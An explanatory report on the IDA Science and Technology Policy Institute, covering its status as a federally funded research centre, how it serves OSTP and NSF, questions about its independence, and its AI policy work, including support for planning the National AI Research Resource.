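# The IDA Science and Technology Policy Institute and its AI policy analysis for the White House

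## How the institute is set up, tasked and staffed

The Science and Technology Policy Institute (STPI) is a research centre in Washington, DC, that analyses science and technology policy for the United States government. Its main client is the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the President and coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, sponsors the centre, and the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) has run it since 2003. STPI's subjects range from deep-sea drilling ships to cancer trials and space weather, and artificial intelligence (AI) makes up a modest share of them. In fiscal year 2024, its AI work included helping a White House advisory council with a report on AI in science, working on a shared national pool of computing for AI researchers,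 and studying AI in universities and the federal workforce.

STPI is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a privately run body that does long-term research or analysis for the government under special contracting rules. Its researchers are not civil servants. Unlike a typical think tank, it is not free to pick its subjects and publish what it likes. IDA runs two other FFRDCs: the Systems and Analyses Center, which works for the Pentagon's leadership, and the Center for Communications and Computing.

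### What FFRDC status gives and forbids

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for buying goods and services, sets the terms for FFRDCs. An agency may sponsor one to meet a long-term research need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. Each agreement lasts up to five years, and the agency may renew it after a review. The centre gets greater access than ordinary contractors do to government and supplier data, some of it sensitive or proprietary, and to federal employees and facilities.

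In return for this access, an FFRDC must work in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It may not use what it learns from its privileged position to compete with private firms, or bid against them for federal contracts other than contracts to run an FFRDC. It may work for agencies other than its sponsor only where the sponsoring agreement allows.

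Two projects in IDA's *Report to the President* (2024), STPI's annual report for fiscal 2024, show why a client would want such an arrangement. STPI helps OSTP with its part in the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the interagency body that reviews foreign deals for risks to national security. A consultancy with technology companies among its clients would be an awkward choice for that work. STPI also summarized the replies sent back by American embassies after the State Department asked host countries about their plans for research facilities.

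The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes creating another FFRDC, at the Department of Commerce, arguing that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth to support the department's work on AI. Unlike STPI, which does policy analysis, the proposed laboratory would advance the science of AI and look for security risks in AI systems.

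### From critical technologies to science policy

Congress created the institute in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1991 (Public Law 101-510) and called it the Critical Technologies Institute. The RAND Corporation, a much older nonprofit with its own history of defence research, ran it for its first decade. In 1998, in the National Science Foundation Authorization Act (Public Law 105-207), Congress gave the institute its present name and four duties:

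- to assemble timely and authoritative information on significant developments and trends in science and technology, in the United States and abroad;
- to analyse that information, with particular attention to what the federal government's research portfolio contains and how it bears on national and interagency issues;
- to initiate studies of the alternatives for keeping the United States strong in science and technology over the long term;
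- to give technical support, when the director of OSTP asks for it, to panels of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of outside experts, and to interagency committees concerned with science.

IDA took over from RAND in 2003 and has kept the contract since.

In practice, STPI seems to work almost entirely under the fourth duty, or something close to it, although Congress also told it to *initiate* studies, which sounds like permission to choose its own questions. Many entries in the 2024 annual report begin with a client's request ("OSTP asked STPI", "NSF asked STPI"), and IDA presents none of the projects as STPI's own idea. The client is therefore the first place to look for the reason STPI studied a given AI question in a given year.

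### Why OSTP comes first although NSF holds the contract

IDA calls OSTP the institute's "primary sponsor", although the contract is with NSF. Under the acquisition rules, when several agencies share an FFRDC, the primary sponsor is the lead agency that manages it. IDA uses the term more loosely, to mean the office whose questions the staff prioritize.

The institute's founding purpose supports that usage. Congress set it up to inform OSTP's decisions, and OSTP's director can call on it to support PCAST and the interagency committees. NSF provides the money and handles the contracting. The roles are probably split this way because OSTP is a small office inside the Executive Office of the President with a small budget, while NSF handles thousands of research awards and contracts.

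NSF is also a customer. It ordered a cost analysis for a new scientific drilling ship after it decided to stop supporting the old one, and it has ordered several of STPI's AI studies. Other agencies buy work too, "with the encouragement of the Director of OSTP", as Kristen Kulinowski, then STPI's director, wrote in the 2024 report's letter to the President. IDA's January 2026 fact sheet, *Science and Technology Policy Institute*, lists sponsors including the National Institutes of Health (NIH), NASA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the departments of Commerce and Energy. It lists Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology separately.

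### How a task runs

STPI's leaders meet often with OSTP's director and staff, and IDA says a "flexible tasking process" keeps the institute working on OSTP's top priorities and on problems as they come up. The process is flexible because the contract is a standing one, so a client can give a new question to an existing team without holding a new competition for each study.

A 2024 task on human "omic" data, meaning large-scale biological data about people, such as their genomes, shows the sequence. President Biden had signed Executive Order 14117 to keep hostile countries from getting Americans' sensitive data. The order required OSTP and three other White House bodies to report to the President on the risks, costs and benefits of regulating transactions in human omic data. OSTP asked STPI how a new rule would affect research, the biotechnology economy, health, pandemic preparedness and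 American competitiveness. STPI's researchers interviewed people in the field, surveyed stakeholders, synthesised the peer-reviewed literature, and gathered data on clinical trials and international publications. They delivered a final report and briefing to the Executive Office of the President, then presented their findings to officials from the agencies writing the rule.

The President gave an order, and OSTP turned part of it into a question, which STPI answered. The White House bodies were still responsible for reporting to the President, and the agencies had to write the rule.

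STPI's products vary with the client's need. For a question about antibiotic waste, it wrote four short documents, on Britain, the United States, Brazil and India, which OSTP used in talks at a United Nations meeting. For a planned reserve of emergency computing power, it ran a day-long exercise with participants from nine government agencies, three FFRDCs and two academic institutions, and wrote up the lessons. STPI also often summarises public comments. An agency publishes a request for information (RFI), a notice inviting anyone to comment on a policy question, and STPI analyses the replies so that officials can use them. It did this for a federal plan on environmental justice research and, in 2024, for the pilot of the national AI computing resource.

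Some tasks also involve drafting government documents. For the national plan on civil Earth observations, STPI helped with the writing and then worked through successive rounds of edits from the agencies, the public, the co-chairs of the responsible subcommittee, the Executive Office of the President and the White House counsel. IDA says STPI "adjudicated" the later rounds.

IDA's *Science and Technology Policy Institute (STPI) Fellowship* explains, in its questions and answers for applicants, that because STPI is an FFRDC, its staff "are not directly involved in making policy" and that its role is to inform those who do. This is formally right, since officials approve the text and put their names to it. But someone who reconciles conflicting edits to a national plan is working very close to the policy, and the officials' authority over the text is little guide to how much of the wording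 STPI researchers first drafted.

Whether STPI's work is published depends heavily on the client. NSF sent Congress its own report on a possible AI scholarship programme, drawing on three reports that STPI had prepared for it. The National Science and Technology Council, through which federal agencies issue joint research strategies, published a report on research infrastructure that STPI had helped to prepare. In its 2024 annual report, IDA mentions STPI publishing its own report for only one project, on gaps in wildfire science. The other project entries usually end with a briefing or a delivery to the client, so outsiders know much of STPI's work only from a paragraph in an annual report. IDA does not say there who decides what is made public, but the pattern suggests that the client usually does.

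### People and money

STPI is small, with about 40 staff and $4.74 million in NSF funding in 2020. Its total income that year may have been higher, since other agencies also commission studies. The 2020 figures may be out of date, and IDA's January 2026 fact sheet doesn't include a headcount.

NSF's finances are a reason for caution about STPI's future. In the National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), the administration asked for $3.96 billion in discretionary funding, 55% below the 2025 level. Congress may provide more, as it did for 2026, when the administration asked for $3.90 billion and Congress appropriated $8.75 billion. STPI's contract is too small a share of either total for these figures to show what will happen to it, but an agency that had to absorb a cut of that size would presumably review all its spending closely.

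According to the 2024 report, most of the research staff's degrees are in mathematics, the physical and life sciences, and engineering. The rest are in law, social science, communication and history. The 2026 fact sheet adds economists, and most researchers hold a master's degree or a doctorate. Neither description lists computer science separately, though it may be counted under mathematics or engineering. STPI can also borrow researchers from its larger sister centre for defence work, according to IDA's *About STPI*. This matters because the institute is small and has a dozen subject areas to cover.

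STPI's junior staff include its Science Policy Fellows, recent graduates whom IDA employs full-time for two years. They review literature, analyse data, write memos and present findings to clients. In early 2026, IDA's *STPI Science Policy Fellows* listed two people, Victoria Dozer, who had studied astronomy, and Alec Weigel, whose degrees are in biochemistry, Portuguese and liberal arts. IDA promises a new cohort every year, but both joined in 2024, so either nobody joined in 2025 or the list was out of date.

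Kulinowski returned to IDA in 2021 to lead STPI. Asha Balakrishnan succeeded her on 25 October 2025, according to IDA's *Asha Balakrishnan Named Director, Science and Technology Policy Institute* (2025). Balakrishnan is a mechanical engineer with a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She joined STPI in 2007, has supported OSTP under five presidential administrations, and was deputy director before her promotion. She specialises in space policy, the evaluation of research programmes and science education, not AI.

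In May 2026, IDA created the post of executive vice president above STPI's director and appointed Bram Lillard to it (IDA, 2026). The post covers both STPI, which serves the White House, and the Systems and Analyses Center, which serves the Pentagon. Lillard's job includes shaping the research agenda and dealing with sponsors.

It is harder to say who does the AI work, because the annual report names its two authors, Thomas Olszewski and Kulinowski, but not the researchers on the AI projects it describes.

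### Horizon fellows

Policy organisations can also get people who know AI through outside fellowships. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, trains people with backgrounds in AI, biotechnology or other emerging technologies and places them for fixed terms in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

Horizon pays its fellows a full-time salary and benefits from the start of the placement, while the host organisation supervises and directs their work, according to the advert in PCDN's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. A notice on Rutgers's careers site puts the salary between $78,000 and $190,000 or more, depending on experience, and says applicants need no policy background. For the class that starts in summer 2027, Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes part-time remote training from January to March, followed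 by a placement of up to two years in Washington. Some fellows work at more than one host organisation. Brian O'Neil, for example, was to begin at a think tank, the Council on Strategic Risks, before moving to the executive branch, according to Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O'Neil ('25) Enters the Policy World*.

The public evidence does not establish whether STPI has hosted a Horizon fellow. The hosts that Horizon names in its adverts include the defence, homeland security and commerce departments, the White House, congressional committees and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown, but not STPI. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that first funded Horizon, ran a similar Technology Policy Fellowship. When it introduced the first class of 15, ten were going to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress, but none to STPI.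 IDA lists two Science Policy Fellows at STPI and describes neither as a Horizon fellow. These omissions are weak evidence against a placement, because adverts tend to name the best-known hosts and STPI's list covers only its own scheme.

The question matters because an STPI placement would heighten an old worry about Horizon, that a donor with strong views on AI and past ties to an AI company ends up paying for the people who advise on the rules. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* ties Horizon to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people regard advanced AI as a grave danger. It describes two fellows who worked on export controls, a policy that many in the movement favour. One was at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other at the Commerce Department bureau that administers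 the controls, and both received offers to stay on in government. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* adds that Open Philanthropy, which funds Horizon, was also an early backer of OpenAI, one of the companies that AI policy affects most.

Horizon's supporters answer that government is short of technical staff. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity evaluator's case for giving to Horizon, attributes the shortage to slow hiring and pay far below the private sector's, and cites Horizon's bipartisan advisory board as a strength. Horizon's terms more directly address the suspicion that fellows take instructions from a donor, because they have the host, not Horizon, direct the fellow's work. Horizon still chooses who enters the pool, however, and people bring their convictions to work. An FFRDC, unlike a congressional office,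 also has a duty to stay free of organisational conflicts of interest. Before STPI put a fellow on an AI task, it would have to satisfy itself that the outside salary created no such conflict.

### Can a centre with one main client be independent?

The same doubt would apply to STPI even without outside fellows. Olszewski and Kulinowski (2025), in *Report to the President*, call STPI "an independent, objective source of analyses" for OSTP and other federal organisations. But STPI exists to serve OSTP, its staff meet OSTP's constantly, and a disappointed White House could stop asking it questions. Its analysts therefore have an obvious motive to avoid unwelcome answers.

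The 2024 project list gives the objection some support. That year STPI worked on environmental justice, climate-related migration, the reporting of hate crimes and scientific integrity in federal agencies. All were priorities of the Biden administration, and most reached STPI through a presidential order, memorandum or strategy. STPI is therefore not strongly independent in its choice of subjects.

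But the FFRDC rules govern how the centre conducts itself once it has a question, and do not promise independence of that kind. They work mainly by removing commercial temptations. STPI has no shareholders, and it cannot recommend a programme and then bid against private firms for the contract to build it. It also helps a little that NSF holds the contract while OSTP receives most of the advice. The agreement can run for five years, longer than most OSTP directors serve, which gives the staff some reason to protect a reputation that the next administration will also care about.

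These are good answers to the charge that STPI might sell its conclusions, but they are weaker against the possibility that it softens them, because no contracting rule can detect a finding that an analyst decided not to press. Publication is the usual remedy because it lets outsiders compare the advice with the policy. But in her letter to the President, Kulinowski offered STPI's objective analysis "with complete discretion". Discretion may well make the advice franker, but it also means the public has to trust that the advice is frank.

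Still, there is some evidence that STPI is willing to report problems to its client. When OSTP asked it to test the proposed reserve of emergency computing power, STPI reported gaps in the plan's scope and identified gaps in the agencies' legal authority to cooperate as a major obstacle. It also recommended bringing in the industry, academic and disaster experts the plan still lacked.

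## Work on national AI strategy and for White House advisers

The federal government sets out its priorities for AI research in the National AI R&D Strategic Plan, first issued in 2016 and updated in 2019 and 2023. The plan describes the problems agencies should focus their research money on, but provides no funding. STPI's one documented contribution is an analysis of public comments submitted after a 2018 request. The institute has worked more regularly for PCAST, the President's council of outside experts, including on a 2024 report about AI in research.

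### How the government writes its AI research plan

A team of 27 federal employees drafted the 2023 version. Ten of them worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), the new edition kept relevant text from the 2016 and 2019 editions. The changes drew on the government's evaluation of the 2019 plan and on public replies to a request for information.

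The Select Committee on AI, a group of senior officials within the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), published the plan as a report. OSTP, STPI's main client, was in charge of the process because its director, then Arati Prabhakar, chaired both the committee and the council.

The plan has changed slowly. The 2016 version had seven strategies:

- long-term investment in AI research;
- collaboration between people and AI;
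- ethical, legal and social questions;
- safety and security;
- shared datasets and testing environments;
- standards and benchmarks;
- the research workforce.

The 2019 update added an eighth strategy, on partnerships between government and the private sector. In 2023 the government judged those eight still broadly valid and added a ninth, on international collaboration. It also added newer concerns to the existing strategies, such as measuring and managing the risks of generative AI. Because the 2023 update kept so much of the earlier text, outside advice could make the most visible difference in the additions.

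### STPI's part in each version

It is unclear whether STPI had any part in the 2016 plan, but it had a role in the 2019 update. In September 2018 the office that coordinates federal computing research published a request for information on the 2016 plan's priorities, and OSTP asked STPI to analyse the responses. According to STPI's *Report to the President Fiscal Year 2019* (2021), its researchers sorted the responses by the plan's seven strategies and by six priorities from a report on a 2018 AI summit, and counted how often particular terms appeared. They grouped the results into seven areas: workforce, data diversity, bias, privacy, research planning, public-private partnerships and investment.

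Sorting comments under an old plan's headings helps officials see which parts people want to change. It is less useful for finding what the plan left out, because comments that fit no heading are easily lost. That may be why OSTP also wanted a second set of headings and the word counts. Word counts measure how often people raised a subject, not how well they argued. Because people choose whether to answer an RFI, the totals are also a poor guide to opinion among researchers in general.

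STPI's analysis may have influenced the 2019 plan, since the plan's new strategy was about public-private partnerships, one of STPI's seven areas. But officials could have taken the idea directly from the comments, or had it before they asked for any. IDA does not claim that the plan's drafters used STPI's analysis.

STPI probably did little or no work on the 2023 plan. It was not on the writing team, but that proves little because it often helps officials with their drafts. For a federal report on automated vehicles, for instance, it drafted the questions to agencies, organised their answers and supported the writing. IDA usually lists such help in its annual reports. The Science and Technology Policy Institute's *Report to the President Fiscal Year 2023* (2024), which covers the year in which the plan appeared, lists none for the AI plan, and neither do the reports for the three years before.

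The government has since begun work on a replacement. On 29 April 2025 it issued a request for information on a new plan, and it later posted 333 responses. It is unclear whether the new plan has come out or whether STPI analysed the responses. The institute's annual report for fiscal 2024 could not have mentioned any such analysis, because the period it covers ended seven months before the request.

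### Comparing the United States with other countries

Separately from the plan, OSTP has also asked STPI for background on what other governments are doing in AI. In one request, OSTP asked how Chinese government spending on non-defence AI research differed in kind from American spending. China's State Council had issued an AI development plan in 2017 that told ministries, local governments and companies to invest.

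STPI developed a method for assessing the different ways China funds AI work. Some resembled American funding, but some of the major ones had no American counterpart, according to STPI's *Report to the President Fiscal Year 2020* (2021). Comparing the two governments' headline totals would therefore mislead a White House that wants to know whether China is outspending it. STPI published the finding in this public report and gave OSTP a separate report on the method.

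The following year, at OSTP's request, STPI collected the technology strategies of US allies and partners, and of groups such as the European Union and NATO, and picked out specific recommendations. AI was one of five technologies of interest, according to STPI's *Report to the President Fiscal Year 2021* (2022). IDA does not say which of the recommendations, if any, OSTP adopted.

### The biometrics comments

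STPI's best-described work with public comments on AI was about biometric technologies, which use physical or behavioural traits, such as a face or a voice, to identify people or draw conclusions about them. The work was part of a White House initiative to define a "Biometric Bill of Rights". STPI's *Report to the President Fiscal Year 2022* (2022) describes the steps it took.

OSTP first issued a request for information (RFI) on which biometric technologies people were using or planning to use, who was using them and in which fields, what rules or practices governed their use, and whom they might affect. It then hosted two public listening sessions. STPI facilitated the sessions and wrote a summary of the oral and written comments.

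Respondents raised many issues from many points of view, but STPI picked out several general concerns:

- privacy, and people's ability to control who sees and uses their biometric data;
- discriminatory bias in biometric systems that run on AI;
- surveillance that discourages people from speaking or associating freely;
- the security of sensitive biometric information;
- the need for clear limits on where, when and how anyone may use the technology.

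Respondents also urged OSTP to keep consulting people as the government developed voluntary standards, ethical guidelines and best practices for testing, certifying and approving uses of the technology.

In October 2022 OSTP published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding statement of five principles for automated systems. The principles call for safe and effective systems, protection against algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative. The principles on discrimination and privacy closely match concerns in STPI's summary. OSTP had collected the comments for the same broad initiative, so its staff very likely had the summary while they worked on the Blueprint.

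Little else connects the summary to the Blueprint. Civil liberties groups and researchers had warned about biased face recognition and loss of privacy for years, so OSTP's staff had little need of the summary to learn about either problem. The Blueprint also covers many kinds of automated systems, from hiring software to medical tools, while the RFI covered only biometrics. Showing that the comments changed the text would require a draft from before the summary arrived, or a passage that follows an unusual suggestion from a respondent.

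Even if such a passage turned up, the credit would belong mainly to the person who made the suggestion. STPI's influence would come from choosing what to put in the summary. A busy official may read the summary and few of the submissions behind it, and so could easily miss a point that STPI left out. Outsiders can check this influence only where they have both the submissions and the summary.

### The National AI Initiative Office

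Congress provided for the National AI Initiative Office (NAIIO) in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The office is part of OSTP, coordinates federal AI work, and gives technical and administrative support to the Select Committee on AI. IDA names no project for the office in its annual reports for fiscal 2021 to 2024, though it would seem a natural client for STPI.

STPI's work on quantum technology makes the gap more noticeable. IDA repeatedly names the National Quantum Coordination Office, OSTP's similar office for that field, as a client. STPI helped it draft a plan for carrying out the national quantum strategy, wrote memos on how to assess the national programme, and in September 2024 delivered a report on quantum networking research around the world. If STPI had done as much for NAIIO, IDA would probably have mentioned it.

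NAIIO's staff could have made a few of the requests attributed to OSTP, because NAIIO is part of OSTP and IDA often writes only that "OSTP asked STPI" for something. The closest confirmed work is STPI's support for the task force that planned the National AI Research Resource, which the same act created. But the task force was separate from NAIIO, and NSF set it up in coordination with OSTP.

### The proposal to support the National AI Advisory Committee

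The 2020 act also created the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a group of outside experts that advises the President and NAIIO. NIST administers the committee (NIST 2023). In 2022 NIST announced that it intended to give IDA the job of supporting it without a competition.

FedScoop's *Institute for Defense Analyses expected to support National AI Advisory Committee* reports that IDA would do research when the committee or its working groups asked for it, prepare fact sheets and memos before meetings, and outline the discussions. It would identify concerns about American competitiveness in AI, the state of AI science, international standards, the national AI initiative and the R&D plan. It would also draft the committee's report and finalise it after public comment. The work would run from 15 September 2022 to 14 September 2023 under STPI's existing contract.

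NIST cited IDA's experience of handling confidential data without conflicts of interest, and the need for speed. Congress had given the committee a year from the act's passage to deliver its first report, but the government did not establish the committee until September 2021 and did not fill its seats until April 2022, after the deadline. NIST argued that private firms could not match IDA's mix of research and policy knowledge in the time Congress allowed. It gave companies until 4 August to argue for a competition instead.

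The point about conflicts of interest has some merit. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) lists among the committee's members a senior vice president of Google, a co-founder of Anthropic and an executive at Salesforce, all companies with a stake in federal AI policy. Support staff with no commercial interest would be a sensible counterweight. But STPI's tie to OSTP is a different problem. Part of the job was to look for concerns about a national initiative and a research plan that OSTP led, so STPI would have been helping outsiders review its own main client.

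It is not known whether NIST made the award. The committee published its first report in May 2023, well within the proposed contract period. In the acknowledgements, the committee thanks NIST for running it and names many agencies and people who helped, but does not mention IDA or STPI (NAIAC, 2023). It gives no employers for most of the people it credits with making the report possible, so some could have worked for IDA. The committee says its five working groups developed the report's content.

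STPI's annual report is a better guide. The proposed contract period almost exactly matched fiscal 2023, and IDA's account of that year includes no work for NAIAC. It does describe very similar work for the equivalent committee on quantum technology, for which STPI reviewed literature and data, described the workforce, summarized members' conversations with outside experts, and supported the writing of a report published in June 2023. IDA had no obvious reason to describe one job and omit the other, so most likely the NAIAC work either never began or amounted to much less than NIST had proposed.

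NAIAC's first report recommended 24 actions, including funding NAIIO to carry out its full mission and filling vacant AI posts in the Executive Office of the President. If the White House had as few AI staff as those recommendations imply, it had good reason to seek outside help, which makes STPI's absence from NAIIO's work a little more surprising.

### PCAST and AI in research

STPI's support for PCAST is much better established. In fiscal 2022 STPI delivered more than 20 pieces of analysis to the council's working groups. The next year it supported ten working groups and contributed to all seven of the council's reports. Some earlier work also touched on AI, including support for a 2020 PCAST report on "industries of the future", a label OSTP applied to AI and four other fields.

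In April 2024 PCAST published *Supercharging Research: Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Meet Global Challenges*. The council argued that AI could speed up discovery across the sciences, and that the government should help more researchers to use it. It made five recommendations:

- widen access to shared AI resources, such as computing power, data and models;
- open more federal datasets to approved researchers, with safeguards;
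- fund basic and applied AI research that brings together universities, companies, national laboratories and agencies;
- adopt principles of responsible and transparent AI use at every stage of research;
- encourage scientists to try new ways of building AI into their work.

This was one of four PCAST reports that year for which STPI provided "technical input, writing, or review", in the words of the Science and Technology Policy Institute's *Report to the President Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). IDA does not say which of the three applied to the AI report, so STPI's role could have ranged from checking a few facts to drafting whole chapters.

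STPI had a large role in an earlier PCAST report, on biomanufacturing, in 2022. Its researchers wrote background memos, attended the working group's meetings, helped develop the report's main ideas, drafted text, made graphics and compiled the references. If they did the same for the AI report, they contributed to much of the document, but IDA's general description would fit a far smaller role equally well.

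Even if STPI did much of the writing, the recommendations would still be PCAST's, because the council's members decide what to recommend. Some of the advice also matched what the government was already doing. NSF had launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, three months before PCAST called for wider access to shared AI resources. STPI had helped plan that resource, so its researchers could have briefed PCAST in detail on how it might work. But this also means that PCAST was getting some of its support from an institute already involved in a project the council endorsed.

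## Planning the National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a shared pool of computing, data, software and training for American researchers and students. STPI supported the task force that planned it. More is publicly known about this project, including who worked on it, than about most of the institute's AI work.

The case for NAIRR is that modern AI research costs more than most universities can afford. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) estimates the cost of training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns, at about $1.6 million. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. The Task Force argued that computing power and data had become concentrated in large companies, rich universities and national laboratories, and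 that a few companies were drawing the best researchers out of universities.

Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy of Stanford University were among the first to call for a national AI research resource, in late 2019, according to Stanford HAI's *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021). Their institute then worked on legislation with 22 universities and lawmakers of both parties. The idea was therefore well developed before STPI began its research for the Task Force.

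Congress had not yet agreed to build NAIRR when it passed the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. In the act, it told the task force to judge whether the resource was feasible and advisable, and to propose a roadmap covering nine subjects, including ownership, security, civil rights and long-term funding.

The Task Force started in June 2021 with 12 members, four each from government, universities and private organisations. NSF and OSTP each supplied a co-chair, and OSTP's came from NAIIO. Over the next 18 months the members held 11 public meetings, consulted 65 experts and issued two requests for information. The first drew 84 responses, and the second, on the interim report of May 2022, drew 23 or 24 (the final report has both figures). STPI researchers opened a public listening session in June 2022, but only eight people spoke and it ended more than an hour early.

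### STPI's work for the Task Force

STPI wrote four background papers for the members, on these subjects:

- ownership, governance and administration;
- security requirements and controls on users' access;
- testbeds and "living labs", where researchers try out AI systems in simulated or real conditions;
- partnerships and ways of sustaining the resource.

The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed experts and examined case studies, according to the Science and Technology Policy Institute's annual report for fiscal 2021. The first paper, delivered that year, set out options for running NAIRR, the trade-offs between them, and existing arrangements NAIRR could copy. The researchers finished the fourth in fiscal 2022. IDA does not name the authors, which is its usual practice.

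A briefing in February 2022 gives a good idea of how STPI approached the subject of the fourth paper. Lisa Van Pay, Emily Grumbling and Morgan Livingston prepared it, and the NAIRR Task Force (2022) published the slides. The three researchers took several things that NAIRR would need and compared ways of getting each. For computing, they considered three options:

- NAIRR could build its own machines. This would give it more control and might cost less in the long run, but the start would be slow and expensive, and NAIRR would need a large expert staff.
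- It could use computing centres that the government already funded. This would be quicker and cheaper at first, but the centres might have to expand to serve NAIRR as well as their existing users.
- It could work with commercial cloud companies, which update their equipment quickly. But NAIRR would then depend on their products and prices, and researchers would come to rely on them more.

They saw obstacles to every source of data. Companies had plenty of data suited to AI research, such as video, but little incentive to share it. Federal agencies had reliable data but had to meet legal requirements and lacked the means to share it.

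The slides end with the benefits of partnerships but do not recommend one option for computing. The Task Force had already made the main choice in October 2021, when it agreed that NAIRR should draw computing from a mix of sources, according to the White House's *Readout of the Third National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Task Force* (2021). The February briefing may still have helped members think through the consequences of that decision.

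STPI's first paper was better timed, arriving by the end of September 2021. Task Force members discussed draft recommendations on governance the following month. The paper's influence is still hard to isolate because five experts had briefed the members on the same subject in August. The Task Force based its eventual model on a National Research Council review of how agencies share large scientific facilities, such as synchrotrons. STPI's paper may have covered that model too.

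STPI probably contributed most to the writing. Its researchers helped the Task Force's working groups gather information and, according to STPI's fiscal 2022 annual report, assisted with "research for and compilation of" both reports. The final report lists 12 staff and contributors, of whom eight worked at STPI and two elsewhere in IDA.

The schedule for the interim report suggests how the Task Force and STPI divided the work. Working groups of Task Force members were to submit recommendations by 25 February 2022. The full Task Force would receive a first draft on 18 March, and members would comment on it and on a later draft before voting in May. Since the draft was to be sent to the members, someone else presumably put it together, probably STPI's staff. STPI may well have written much of the text, but the recommendations came from the members, who also had the final vote.

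### The January 2023 plan

The Task Force found NAIRR feasible and advisable. Its plan was meant to give many agencies a say while making one responsible for daily operations.

That agency, the "administrative home", would fund the core operations and oversee them through an office of eight to ten federal staff. A steering committee of senior officials from several agencies, chaired by NAIIO's director, would set the strategy and decide which resources to include. An independent operating entity outside the government would do the daily work, including running the web portal, training users, allocating computing time and making the different systems work together. Universities, FFRDCs and companies would provide the computing and data, with funding from the agencies.

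A majority of the Task Force chose NSF as the resource's home. Members had discussed the qualities of an ideal home in October 2022, according to the White House's *Readout of the Tenth Meeting of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2022). The final list of qualities included close ties to AI researchers and experience building the workforce, both of which suited NSF.

This put STPI in a slightly awkward position, because NSF holds STPI's contract and stood to gain from the recommendation. But NSF had only one of the 12 seats, and STPI had no vote. The problem would be more serious if STPI had argued for NSF in its governance paper, but IDA describes the paper as a set of considerations and options.

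NAIRR would also have two zones. NAIRR-Open would follow the usual practices of open science and let users reach its resources with a single login. NAIRR-Secure would keep legally protected data in closed computing environments, where only vetted researchers could work on it.

### The budget

The Task Force estimated the cost at about $2.6 billion over six years. Most of this, $2.25 billion, would pay for computing, data and other resources in three rounds of $750 million, one every two years. Each round would fund at least six providers for up to six years. Once all three rounds were under way, NAIRR would have at least 18 providers and could replace a third of them every two years.

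The operating entity would cost $70 million in the first year and $60 million in each of the next five, or $370 million in all. The report's summary gives a range of $55 million to $65 million a year. An outside evaluator would cost $5 million a year, or $30 million over the six years. The three parts add up to $2.65 billion, which the Task Force rounded down.

The estimate started from one agency's spending on advanced computing from 2016 to 2021. After allowing for unmet demand, the Task Force calculated that about 19,000 users would have needed a little over $1 billion, or $53 million per thousand users. At that rate, $2.25 billion would serve about 42,000 people over six years. Yet the Task Force wanted enough capacity to give 150,000 people 1,000 hours each on machines with four graphics processing units, the chips used for most AI training. The same $2.25 billion could serve that many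 people only if computing becomes much cheaper or most users need far less of it than the earlier group did. Lower average use is plausible because the 150,000 includes students.

NAIRR could serve 75,000 people and let up to 120 teams a year work on projects on the scale of GPT-3. That was an ambitious target for universities in January 2023. But today's leading models take far more computing to train than GPT-3 did, so even the full plan would have left most academic teams far behind the companies building them.

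### From the plan to a pilot

The Task Force had no power to carry out its plan, and it dissolved in April 2023. It left Congress a draft bill that would give NSF a year to establish NAIRR. Lawmakers have since introduced their own versions. A House bill in the current Congress would put OSTP's director, rather than NAIIO's, in charge of the steering body.

The Task Force had also suggested a pilot so that researchers would not have to wait for the full system. According to STPI's annual report for fiscal 2024, several agencies formed a working group on NAIRR after the Task Force's final report, and NSF asked STPI to help assess the available resources and how they could be combined. A pilot would have to start with what agencies and companies could already offer. IDA does not describe STPI's conclusions. NSF announced the pilot on 24 January 2024, under an executive order from President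 Biden.

As part of the pilot, NSF issued a request for information to potential users. STPI analysed the replies, gave a briefing on them in July 2024 and delivered a report in October. IDA's annual report does not give the number of responses or the findings. The analysis came too late to affect the pilot's launch, but it was ready almost a year before NSF began looking for a permanent operator, so it could have influenced what NSF asked that operator to do. NSF had other evidence too. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Jha and Gil, 2024) reports on an NSF workshop in May 2024, where specialists in AI and research computing identified needs for the planned resource.

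### NAIRR in late 2026

The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is making it permanent, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). The Trump administration backed NAIRR in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. That September, NSF invited proposals for an operations centre through its *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), due by 4 February 2026.

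The San Diego Supercomputer Center won the award, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. It will receive $35 million over five years, according to *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). The other current figures in this table come from NSF's programme page and its announcement of the centre.

| | January 2023 plan | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | NSF | NSF |
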